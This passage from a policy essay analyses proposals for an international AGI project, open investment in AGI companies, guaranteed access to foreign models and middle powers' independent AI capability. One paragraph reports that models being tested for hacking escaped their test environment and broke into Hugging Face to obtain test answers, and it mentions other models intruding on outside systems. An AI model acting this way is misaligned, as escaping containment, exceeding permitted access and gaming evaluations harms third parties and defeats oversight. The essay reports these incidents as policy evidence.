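In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model for Forethought into a plan called "Intelsat for AGI". *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill 2026) describes the plan as more like work in progress than a normal publication. The founders would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China, the European Union, Taiwan and very large companies could buy in later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place.

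| Holder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% (5% in equal parts, 5% by population) | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent evenly, each would have to pay for a share of just under 1.9 percent. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the shareholders had to raise that sum, and the reserved 10 percent were free, each percentage point would cost about $11 billion. A country also needs more than 1 percent of the investment to sit on the board of governors, a requirement that would exclude most of the world.

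Suppose that 150 countries with a combined population of 7 billion qualify for the reserved equity. Each would get 5 ÷ 150, or 0.033 percent, from the half divided equally. The other half would add about 0.0007 percent for every million inhabitants, so the two amounts would be the same for a country of 47 million people. The last column of the table below assumes, for illustration, that the project earns $1 trillion a year in profit and pays all of it out.

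| Population | Equal part | Population part | Total | Yearly income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about Tuvalu) | 0.033% | almost nothing | 0.033% | $33,000 |
| 5 million (about New Zealand) | 0.033% | 0.004% | 0.037% | $74 |
| 230 million (about Nigeria) | 0.033% | 0.164% | 0.198% | $8.60 |
| 1.45 billion (about India) | 0.033% | 1.036% | 1.069% | $7.40 |

The payments per head are largest in tiny countries, which have no AI programme to give up. India might one day have a serious programme, and $7.40 per person is a weak incentive to give it up. The shares would be worth far more if AGI multiplied the size of the world economy, as Forethought thinks it might, but a government would have to believe that before joining.

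A small stake also gives its owner little reason to protect the joint project's profits. Suppose a country's own programme would take $100 billion of business from the joint project. A founder with 1.9 percent would bear $1.9 billion of that loss, and a country with Nigeria's stake about $200 million. Either might accept that loss in exchange for AI under its own control. The threat of losing their benefits and all AI-related trade could deter them, so the condition attached to the shares would discourage independent programmes more than the shares themselves would.

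### Who could decide what

The American majority is enough for ordinary questions, but the draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for these major decisions:

- which company develops the AI, and whether a private company may take over the intellectual property
- limits on the values and loyalties that developers may train into it
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whom to exclude from membership, and which non-members are in good standing
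- enforcement and amendments to the treaty

The project's safety policy for scaling up models would also need a two-thirds majority. Budgets would not, although Intelsat's interim agreements protected them. Members need permission to train above a compute limit, and changes to that limit would not need two-thirds either. The treaty leaves them to the organisation, so the United States could apparently lower the limit without any other member's consent.

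If every share carried a vote, a two-thirds majority on a major decision would take 66.67 percent. The United States and the eight other founders together hold 67 percent, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If one of the eight with an average stake voted no, the rest would have 65.1 percent and would need votes from later members. The United States could, however, get the 14.67 points it needs from any of the other members, who together hold 48 percent. It would need 31 percent of their votes, about as tight a constraint as in the original Intelsat, where it needed 12.5 points out of 39, or 32 percent. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes, and the eight smaller founders have only 15 percent.

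This calculation changes if many of the shares have no voting rights, as is the case for company-owned shares. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be 67.5 percent of them, enough for any decision. The same would be true at the beginning, before anyone had bought those shares. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing may carry no votes when non-members hold it. In that case the United States would reach two-thirds once companies held 12 percent. The plan does not make clear whether the majority is two-thirds of all equity or only of voting shares, and an ally would be unwise to sign before settling this.

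The smaller founders' best protection is the separate requirement that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agree to a major decision. Any four could therefore block one, and New Zealand's consent would count as much as Germany's. Forethought's summary of the plan includes this rule, but its draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote. Adding the rule to the treaty would probably be worth more to these countries than another percentage point of equity.

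### Terms for countries that do not join

A country can receive benefits without becoming a member. To be in good standing, it must show that it has obeyed the training limit, and it must not attack members, for example through cyberattacks. It gets equity, a promise to respect its sovereignty, and cheap but restricted access to the project's models over the internet. It can trade in AI products, but only members can buy frontier chips. The treaty also promises it a "fair share" of newly valuable resources but does not define the phrase.

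A non-member that verifiably stops training serves consolidation as well as a member does. This arrangement suits a poor country that could not afford to invest, but it is insecure because the shareholders decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member is in good standing, and the country itself might have no vote.

Like the first Intelsat treaty, this one would be provisional, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The promise of renegotiation was attractive in 1964 because Europe expected to catch up. AGI might instead increase the American lead, leaving the allies with less to bargain with when talks began. Forethought's report on Intelsat concedes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. Founders would therefore have good reason to secure some permanent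 terms before AGI existed. They would also need an exit clause, which the draft treaty lacks, although a country that left after years without its own programme would be far behind.

### Shares without a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a way to spread ownership of AGI companies widely without creating a new international organisation. Under government regulation, one or more companies would develop AGI capable enough to profoundly affect the economy, jobs and national security. People, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies, and governments would promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", because investors could already buy shares in companies such as Alphabet.

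A version with only one company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, could serve a consolidation regime. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival states, could own shares, up to perhaps 20 percent per country. The US government could restrict competitors' access to chips, waive antitrust rules so AGI Corp could buy its competitors, or license only AGI Corp. These measures would consolidate development inside the United States whether or not foreigners owned any shares.

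Owning shares would not necessarily give a country much control. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares have one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while class B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose class C made up 1 percent of all shares and class A the rest. Class C owners would then have 91 percent of the votes, and a country that owned 20 percent of the company, all in class A, would have less than 2 percent. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only examples and would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely.

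The model has advantages over a treaty. It could start immediately, needs little or no public money, and relies on property law that investors already understand. Wealthy and influential people in many countries would own shares, giving them a personal interest in opposing a seizure of the company. Bostrom also argues that the model would be less unequal than a nationalised American project, which would shut out 95.8 percent of the world's population. On a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, Bostrom scores the nationalised project at about 0.96 and estimates global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and people in poor countries would own very little either way unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

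Open investment gives states only a weak reason to restrain their own AI programmes, though, because they can buy class A shares without giving those programmes up. A sovereign wealth fund could sensibly hedge by owning part of AGI Corp and part of a domestic competitor. Bostrom thinks a rival such as China might continue its own work even if it had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect its property. The American government could still restrict sales of the most capable systems, so foreign shareholders might receive dividends without the technology. Bostrom hopes investment would make rivals feel somewhat less urgency to race, and thinks they might step back if the danger from a race became overwhelmingly clear.

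Some states would have reason to prefer a project created by treaty. Taxes on AGI Corp's profits would go mainly to the country where it was incorporated, while an intergovernmental organisation could more easily negotiate an exemption. Bostrom also grants that governments may see an official collaboration as more legitimate than a foreign company. For a country that can already buy shares in AI companies on the stock market, the vote in Forethought's plan is newer than the equity.

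### Speed, concentrated power and minority control

Critics of joint projects expect them to be slow. Forethought lists this among the main drawbacks of its own plan, and warns that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project or lead to fatal mistakes with the AI. To address this, its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. Intelsat's record on speed is mixed. It launched its first satellite eight months after the interim agreements opened for signature, but Comsat had ordered the satellite before they opened. The agreements set targets of basic global coverage in late 1967 and permanent arrangements by 1970, but these were achieved in 1969 and 1973. Delays of two or three years were tolerable for a telephone network but could be very damaging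 for an AGI project, unless the members were using the time to make the AGI safer.

Secrecy is a related difficulty. Intelsat gave its members technical information, but an AGI project would have to protect its models from theft while working with several governments. Bostrom doubts that an international civilian project with staff from many countries could keep its secrets. Forethought would start with countries that already exchange intelligence, but this does not help with Japan, South Korea, Germany or the Netherlands, which are outside the Five Eyes.

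A project that succeeded in becoming the only developer of AGI would also have enormous power. Forethought accepts that regulated private companies might carry less of this risk, but argues that a coalition is safer than one government acting alone. It reasons that each partner would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want to than one leader picked at random. The plan adds physical protections, such as dividing the model's weights among the founders. But the argument about the median leader works only if that leader has real influence. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and control daily operations, so its president would have far more influence than the median leader.

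Checks on power can also come from within the country that runs the project. For a project run by the US government alone, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends an expert board with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject important steps, and planning ahead for insiders' attempts to seize power. Bostrom relies on a division of power between the company and its government, since either could stop a dangerous product. Both arrangements might protect Americans from their own officials, but they would reassure other countries less because neither gives a foreign government a vote on what the United States does with AGI.

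The remaining complaint is that minority members would pay for a project they could not control. In Intelsat for AGI, the other shareholders could never pass a decision that the United States opposed, and at best they could block some decisions. Even if China bought the whole 23 percent for sale, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It argues that other countries should join because, if the United States built AGI alone, they would have no say and might lose all their power. This gives New Zealand a good reason to join, but the argument is weaker for a country that could build AGI itself or help to finance a joint project without the superpowers.

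Supplier states could ask for more than Europe did in 1964, when Europe needed American satellite technology. The United States now depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, and hopes the coalition's modest demands would make the plan acceptable there. The allies might do better to demand more, beginning with a say over budgets and the compute limit. Each added power would make membership more valuable to them, but it would also slow the project and give the United States more reason to build AGI alone.

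## Guaranteeing access to models built elsewhere

A part-owner of a joint project gets dividends and a minority vote, but many governments may care more about whether the models keep working in their ministries, banks and hospitals. Most states need to use frontier AI and have little prospect of building it. A regime might therefore offer them reliable access in exchange for their restraint, and its leaders would give up less control than in a joint project.

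### The case for importing

In *Import Imperatives*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI. Companies with weaker models may lose business to foreign competitors with better ones. Governments may face more AI-written filings and legal challenges than their officials can process. Criminals and hostile states will have models close to the frontier, so defenders will need comparable ones. Leicht admits that all of this is uncertain but thinks the odds are high enough for a responsible government to act on.

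Leicht also thinks middle powers are very unlikely to build such models themselves. The United States and China have more capital, energy, chips and talent, and even the most ambitious projects elsewhere would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier. Companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada can copy frontier advances at lower cost, but governments may mistake them for a route to the frontier. A government that has put a few hundred million into a national champion may keep waiting for it to succeed while pushing businesses and public bodies to use the company's inferior products.

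Leicht would have governments sign long-term framework agreements with foreign developers. These would supply the government directly and set guarantees for private companies that buy access. They should protect the country against three risks:

- The supplier may raise its prices or stop offering its best version. A state can limit this risk by making it easy to swap one company's model for another's.
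- The supplier may run short of computing power and favour its own training runs or its customers at home. A state can't stockpile AI as it can oil, so Leicht suggests buying from data centres in several countries and building some at home.
- The supplier may cut the state off altogether. This would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time, but no importer can fully insure against it. Secure domestic data centres for national-security work would help, and so would a developer like Mistral, if European allies kept it going as a shared fallback.

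Having several suppliers protects a state much better against shortages than against a political cut-off. Suppose a state buys from three American companies, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing to supply it in a given year. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance that Washington orders all of them to stop, the chance of losing all three rises to about 2.1 percent, and a fourth American supplier would barely reduce the risk of a total cut-off.

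Leicht's advice is for buyers and does not include a promise to forgo frontier training. A state that followed it would lose little by making that promise if the regime's training limit allowed it to keep the fallback. Scher and colleagues' limit would rule out a fallback on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, but the limit in Forethought's draft treaty would allow about 250 times the compute used to train that model.

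### Making access hard to withdraw

Forethought published a similar plan in 2026 for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It recommends that they insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces, rather than develop frontier models themselves.

Access might be enough to keep these countries economically important. AI has to be combined with factories, physical labour, expertise and suppliers to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies capture only a small part of the gains, much of the rest will go to other countries. Forethought is optimistic partly because it assumes several frontier companies will sell similar products and push each other's prices down. A regime with only one developer would remove that competition, so it would have to guarantee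 the price as well as the supply.

Forethought lists several ways to secure access. A middle power could host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Hosting would also strengthen the companies' bargaining position with their own government. The middle power could invest in the companies once they go public, again in return for guarantees. It could give Washington diplomatic and military support that Washington would not want to lose, or use AI so heavily that cutting the country off would be expensive for the companies. Heavy use looks like the weakest protection, because a country that runs its economy on a foreign model would usually suffer more from a cut-off than the company would.

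The plan also includes threats. Middle powers could cultivate China as an alternative supplier and threaten to send it chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refused them access. Later they could demand kill switches on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if Washington broke the deal. The first threat works only while China has a frontier programme, so if a consolidation regime brought China in, middle powers would lose this leverage just as they became more dependent on the remaining developer.

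### Access as a condition for binding rules

Poorer states can make fewer threats, but a global regime needs their agreement too. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes binding international rules only for loss of control over frontier AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply to models trained with more than roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. Governments would keep full discretion over most other AI policy.

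Stauffacher argues that a binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support only if the same bargain includes access to AI. Otherwise, countries that already have the technology will appear to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". To avoid repeating the disappointment over Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, access would have to be real, funded and early. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. That figure shows how many states a regime would have to win over, but it is not evidence that access would persuade them.

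The paper recommends three kinds of access: help adapting open models to local languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. None of these would provide a closed frontier model. They might satisfy a country that mainly wants better tools for farming or health care, but they would do much less for one that needs the best available defence against cyberattacks. Like *Chips for Peace*, Stauffacher's rules regulate members' developers without limiting their number, so a consolidation regime would require more of its members.

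### Five forms of guarantee

A promise of access can mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a copy of the model in a government vault. The table lists these forms roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the state can do with it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access through the company's servers | Use the models currently on sale, within the company's terms | The company or its home government |
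| Reserved capacity | Keep important services running when demand is high | The company or its home government |
| Early access for government testers and cyber defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models | The company or its home government |
| Data centre on the buyer's soil | Keep data at home and run services locally | Usually the company or its home government; the host can also close the site |
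| Locally held copy | Run the model without the supplier, and modify it if the terms allow | Nobody abroad, while the state has working chips and power |

Ordinary paid access is easy to buy but offers little protection. Leicht points out that customers usually can't enforce the conditions of access, and that young AI companies often change their prices and the models they offer. A government can also stop the service. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a US government intervention took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

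Reserved capacity protects a state from being crowded out by other customers, but the protection is only as strong as the contract behind it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* said the company would "explore" taking up to 8,000 AI chips in Britain in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, to run its models for public services, finance, research and national security. That statement was not a contract to provide the capacity. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had shelved the project on its own initiative by mid-2026.

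Early access gives defenders time. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and within two months they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. In June it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that one of them was the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which was joining after weeks of concern that Europe was falling behind. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so even a short delay in admitting a country could remove much of the benefit.

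The companies no longer seem to control this kind of access alone. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun deciding who could use the newest models, although an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The administration had still not published its framework in October, so it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A state that wants guaranteed early access may therefore need a promise from Washington as well as from the developer.

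A country could have data centres and chips on its own soil and still lack the newest models to run on them. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Under its security policy for partner countries, OpenAI must approve every person with access to its models. It also reviews the risks before deploying each new model, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain locations.

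Cloud companies offer some variations. Microsoft lets customers keep their own encryption keys so it can't read their data. In France, a company controlled by the defence group Thales runs a cloud on Google's technology, which helps keep data out of reach of American authorities. These arrangements are better at protecting data than at guaranteeing continued service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that the companies are still subject to American law. Local data centres can also be physically attacked. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

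A locally held copy is the only form of access that keeps working after the supplier withdraws. It can be an open-weight model, which Microsoft (2026) acknowledges the original developer cannot control once it is released. A developer could also install a closed model in a facility cut off from the internet and run by cleared local staff. Several cloud companies already sell such isolated systems for defence and intelligence work, though Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of them are. The copy would fall behind as newer models appeared, but a government would have time to arrange a replacement.

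A consolidation regime would need some way to respond if a member accepted access to a model and then trained a forbidden one. It could cut off a paid service the same day, but if the member held a local copy, it could only withhold the next version. The more secure the guarantee is for the member, the less useful it is for enforcing restraint. As a compromise, the regime could give members isolated copies and make regular updates conditional on inspections. A government wrongly accused of cheating could then keep its essential services running, while one that really cheated would fall further behind with each missed update.

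### Access in exchange for safety commitments

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance held a workshop on this kind of bargain on 17 June 2026. Their memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. Many countries can meet most of their needs with cheaper, "good enough" models, but may still want the best ones for a few purposes. The memo does not mention a ban on frontier training, though that could be one of the commitments.

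The memo names three obstacles. Many governments do not currently see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, so they would want leverage of their own to back up any assurance. The June suspension deepened this distrust. It drew attention to dangerous capabilities, but the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington had a "kill switch".

The second obstacle is that some states have little to trade. The United States might want India's data or Brazil's energy, but the memo identifies no clear leverage for countries without such assets. Even countries that have them may be able to threaten to withhold them only once, because providers would then look for other sources. A consolidation regime could ease this problem because, unlike an ordinary exporter, it would value the cooperation of any country to which a banned project might move. A state with no realistic AI programme might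 get little in return for cooperating, but subsidised access for a small country could also be cheap to provide.

The third is that governments disagree about which risks matter. Many worry about dependence on foreign companies and about jobs, especially in the informal sector, and consider catastrophic accidents unlikely. They could still accept the bargain, because a state need not share the fears behind the regime to think that good access is worth a promise not to train frontier models. They are less likely to enforce that promise, since officials who consider a rule pointless are unlikely to spend much money or political effort on catching violators. According to the memo, attitudes could change if widely available models began to cause serious harm across borders, for example by disabling critical infrastructure.

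### What current programmes ask for

The main programmes that sell or grant access abroad do not make it conditional on restraint in frontier development. The largest American government effort began with an executive order to promote exports of "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The conditions in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) apply mainly to the sellers. For instance, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American, and consortia may not include companies from "countries of concern". Export controls can still limit who uses the products and for what, but the call does not require buyers to give up their own models.

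In exceptional cases, the policy allows a package for a foreign country to include models from that country's own developer. At a summit in India in 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios presented this as a way to help partners build domestic technology industries, according to the Atlantic Council. The policy could bring foreign developers closer to the United States, but it supports companies that a strict consolidation regime would be designed to keep below the frontier.

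The programme drew 78 applications by its deadline in June, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department chose the first 33 consortia for the programme, which it now calls the American SI Exports Program (for "Super Intelligence"). According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Applications for single deals, which need not include the full package, opened on 30 November.

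Winning customers from China is the programme's main strategic purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, recommends concentrating on treaty allies and important swing states in the Global South. A seller competing for those customers has good reason to avoid demands that its competitor does not make. Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) warns that foreign governments already fear being locked in to American suppliers and have had little say in what the programme offers them.

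OpenAI for Countries combines commercial and political terms. When it launched the programme, OpenAI (2025) said it would help build data centres in partner countries, provide customised versions of ChatGPT and contribute to national start-up funds. Partners would invest in its Stargate data-centre project, and thus in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI coordinates the partnerships with the US government, and one of its stated principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The programme does not ask partners to stop developing their own models.

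By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had counted 18 of these initiatives. About half involved Stargate, and six were only about education. Iceland, which had less money to offer, traded language data for access. Project Glasswing requires security precautions from its partners. This is closer to the Carnegie and Stanford bargain, but the precautions cover how an organisation handles the model, not what its government may build.

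Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told governments that every country needs to build its own "sovereign AI", and the company sells them chips, training software and open-weight models for the purpose. Meinhardt and colleagues found Nvidia-backed AI data centres, finished or under way, in 25 countries. Sales of this kind reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Most of these centres are far too small for frontier training, but a regime that discouraged national AI projects would still work against the interests of one of the most powerful companies in the American supply chain.

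States can therefore buy most kinds of access today without promising to limit their own training, so a regime that required this promise for the same service would be threatening to penalise states that refused. It could offer them more by guaranteeing reliable access. Commerce's programme explicitly guarantees neither export licences nor financing, and Just Security notes that some foreign banks, telecoms companies and utilities may want assurances that no commercial contract can provide. A government-backed guarantee of price, capacity and continued service would be new, and a state might accept limits on its training to get it.

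## The case for staying outside and keeping independent capability

Even with well-guaranteed access, a member state would depend on someone else to train frontier models. Some researchers want mid-sized economies to build their own instead, and others want them to keep at least enough capability to change suppliers. No consolidation regime exists today, so most of these researchers are arguing against dependence on American and Chinese companies. But their argument applies at least as strongly to a regime with only one developer, because its members would have no second supplier.

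### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for building independent capability. This Oxford memo, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is written for "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

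They see two bad options for such a country. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the states that control them could copy its data, cut off its service, withhold the best capabilities or demand worse terms of trade. Government use is especially risky, because a company can change suppliers but citizens can't opt out of the tax office. If the country instead limits its use of foreign AI, it may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. The gap could widen quickly once AI speeds up AI research. The memo compares four ways out, in a table adapted from an earlier proposal by Public AI for an "Airbus for AI":

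| Strategy | Distance from the frontier | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months, and suppliers can restrict access | Exposed to cut-offs and licence terms | Low at first, with high continuing dependence |
| Adopt open models | More than six months, and perhaps growing | Less foreign dependence, but still some | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Partial, and may require foreign owners | High for each country |
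| Form a multinational partnership | Could reach the frontier | Shared control and guaranteed access | Shared |

The memo rates only the partnership favourably on all three counts, though importing closed models and adopting open ones score equally well on cost. The partnership is also the only one of the four strategies that nobody has tried at the frontier. The four options do not include membership in a consolidation regime. A joint project that gave members real votes would offer much of what is listed in the table's last row, so the table is a stronger argument against buying access than against part-ownership.

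### What the bridge powers could pool

The economic argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the memo, compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many copies are printed. If n countries share a training cost F equally, each pays F/n, plus the cost of running the model for its own population, which it would pay anyway.

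Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. Ten equal partners could buy that cluster for about $2 billion each. The projections assume that costs keep growing at past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and they warn that this method is unreliable. Belfield estimates that a cluster typically costs around ten times as much as the training run, which would put the 2028 cluster at $66 billion. Forethought expects a $1 trillion training run by the end of the decade. A developer also has to pay for experiments, failed attempts and several training runs per generation.

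The bridge powers start with little computing power. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in known clusters and China had 231,000, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. The memo relies on Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, a large French machine due in 2026, and five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would have been a big addition in 2025, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, and that 72 percent of the world's total since 2022 has gone to the United States.

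Talent looks more promising. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. This count includes a Canadian who has spent a whole career in California, so it measures how many people a partnership might try to attract but is weak evidence of how many would move. Abecassis and colleagues think high salaries, good infrastructure and a commitment to responsible development could bring many of them home. The partners could also share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it, which is expensive for a single developer.

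Energy and chips used to be hard to pool because a training run needed one enormous site. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) proposes distributed training, in which data centres in several countries train the same model together. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest distributed training techniques at the scale of the largest models.

The memo's proposed organisation would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that researchers could work in large groups. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might receive licences to the models in proportion to their contributions. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its appointed leaders. The organisation would spend part of its budget on many small, exploratory projects and part on a few large training runs, in the hope that new methods would make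 up for having fewer chips.

### Access is not safety

The researchers Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey added a safety argument in *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They begin with the June suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, which showed how dependent Europe was, and then turn to the events of July. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems.

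Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that safety depends on decisions made during training and testing, such as whether a developer rewards honesty or accidentally reinforces bad behaviour. Members of a partnership could influence these decisions, whereas a customer could not, even with perfect access. A small group of countries might start a partnership and admit others later. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and finance.

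This is a good argument that assured access is not a complete offer, but a weaker argument for a separate project. The harm OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face did not depend on its being a customer, and a European developer with excellent training methods would not have prevented it. To reduce that danger, a state needs influence over the American and Chinese developers, which it could get only through regulation or an agreement with their governments. A vote on safety policy in a joint project might give it more of that influence than its own model would.

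### More modest kinds of independence

Other advocates of "sovereign AI" don't expect middle powers to reach the frontier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines the term as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. The paper quotes President Macron's remark that there is "no such thing as happy vassalage", but it also says flatly that the EU will not become a frontier AI leader. Chatham House recommends four other approaches:

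- A country can specialise in something the frontier developers need, as the Netherlands has done with ASML. This takes heavy investment, and a foreign buyer may acquire the company, as Google did with Britain's DeepMind in 2014.
- It can align with one superpower in return for privileged access. The United Arab Emirates did this with the United States, and would be badly exposed if American priorities changed.
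- It can share infrastructure and bargaining with its neighbours, which makes it harder for a superpower to isolate any one of them.
- It can hedge by combining foreign models, chips and cloud services with domestic systems where independence matters most. Japan does this, but it requires a lot of expertise and may make every supplier suspicious.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool the expensive parts of AI development, including major training runs, and keep national control over applications. They would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price. They could start with Noetra, a Japanese project to develop robotics models that has investment from 44 companies and organisations. The paper also calls for governments to commit part of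 their purchasing to the new suppliers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. Participating countries could still work with American companies.

Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, part of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, asks for even less, only that a government be able to switch from one model to another. Yadav warns that Chinese open-weight models create their own dependency, because their developers keep the training data and methods secret and users cannot rule out hidden weaknesses. Washington might also treat companies that rely on these models the way it treated buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment.

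None of these approaches necessarily conflicts with a consolidation regime. A member could specialise, build robotics models below the training limit and, if the regime left more than one supplier, use several. Shared training runs would conflict with the regime only if they grew large enough to cross the limit.

### When a model a few months behind is good enough

A state with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the supplier does. If that model meets most of the state's needs, the state gains little from guaranteed access to frontier models.

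On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By 3 December, the best closed model scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that refused to use Chinese models would have to accept a gap of nearly six months. The gap grows daily until the next release, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

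Other measurements vary. For January to May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may mean that public tests overstate open models' abilities.

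A lag like this makes a modest difference to ordinary work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, while the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Both kinds can do jobs that would take a person less than eight hours, and the open ones are cheaper. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) likewise judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. A ministry that wants to translate documents or answer letters has little reason to give up anything for a better model.

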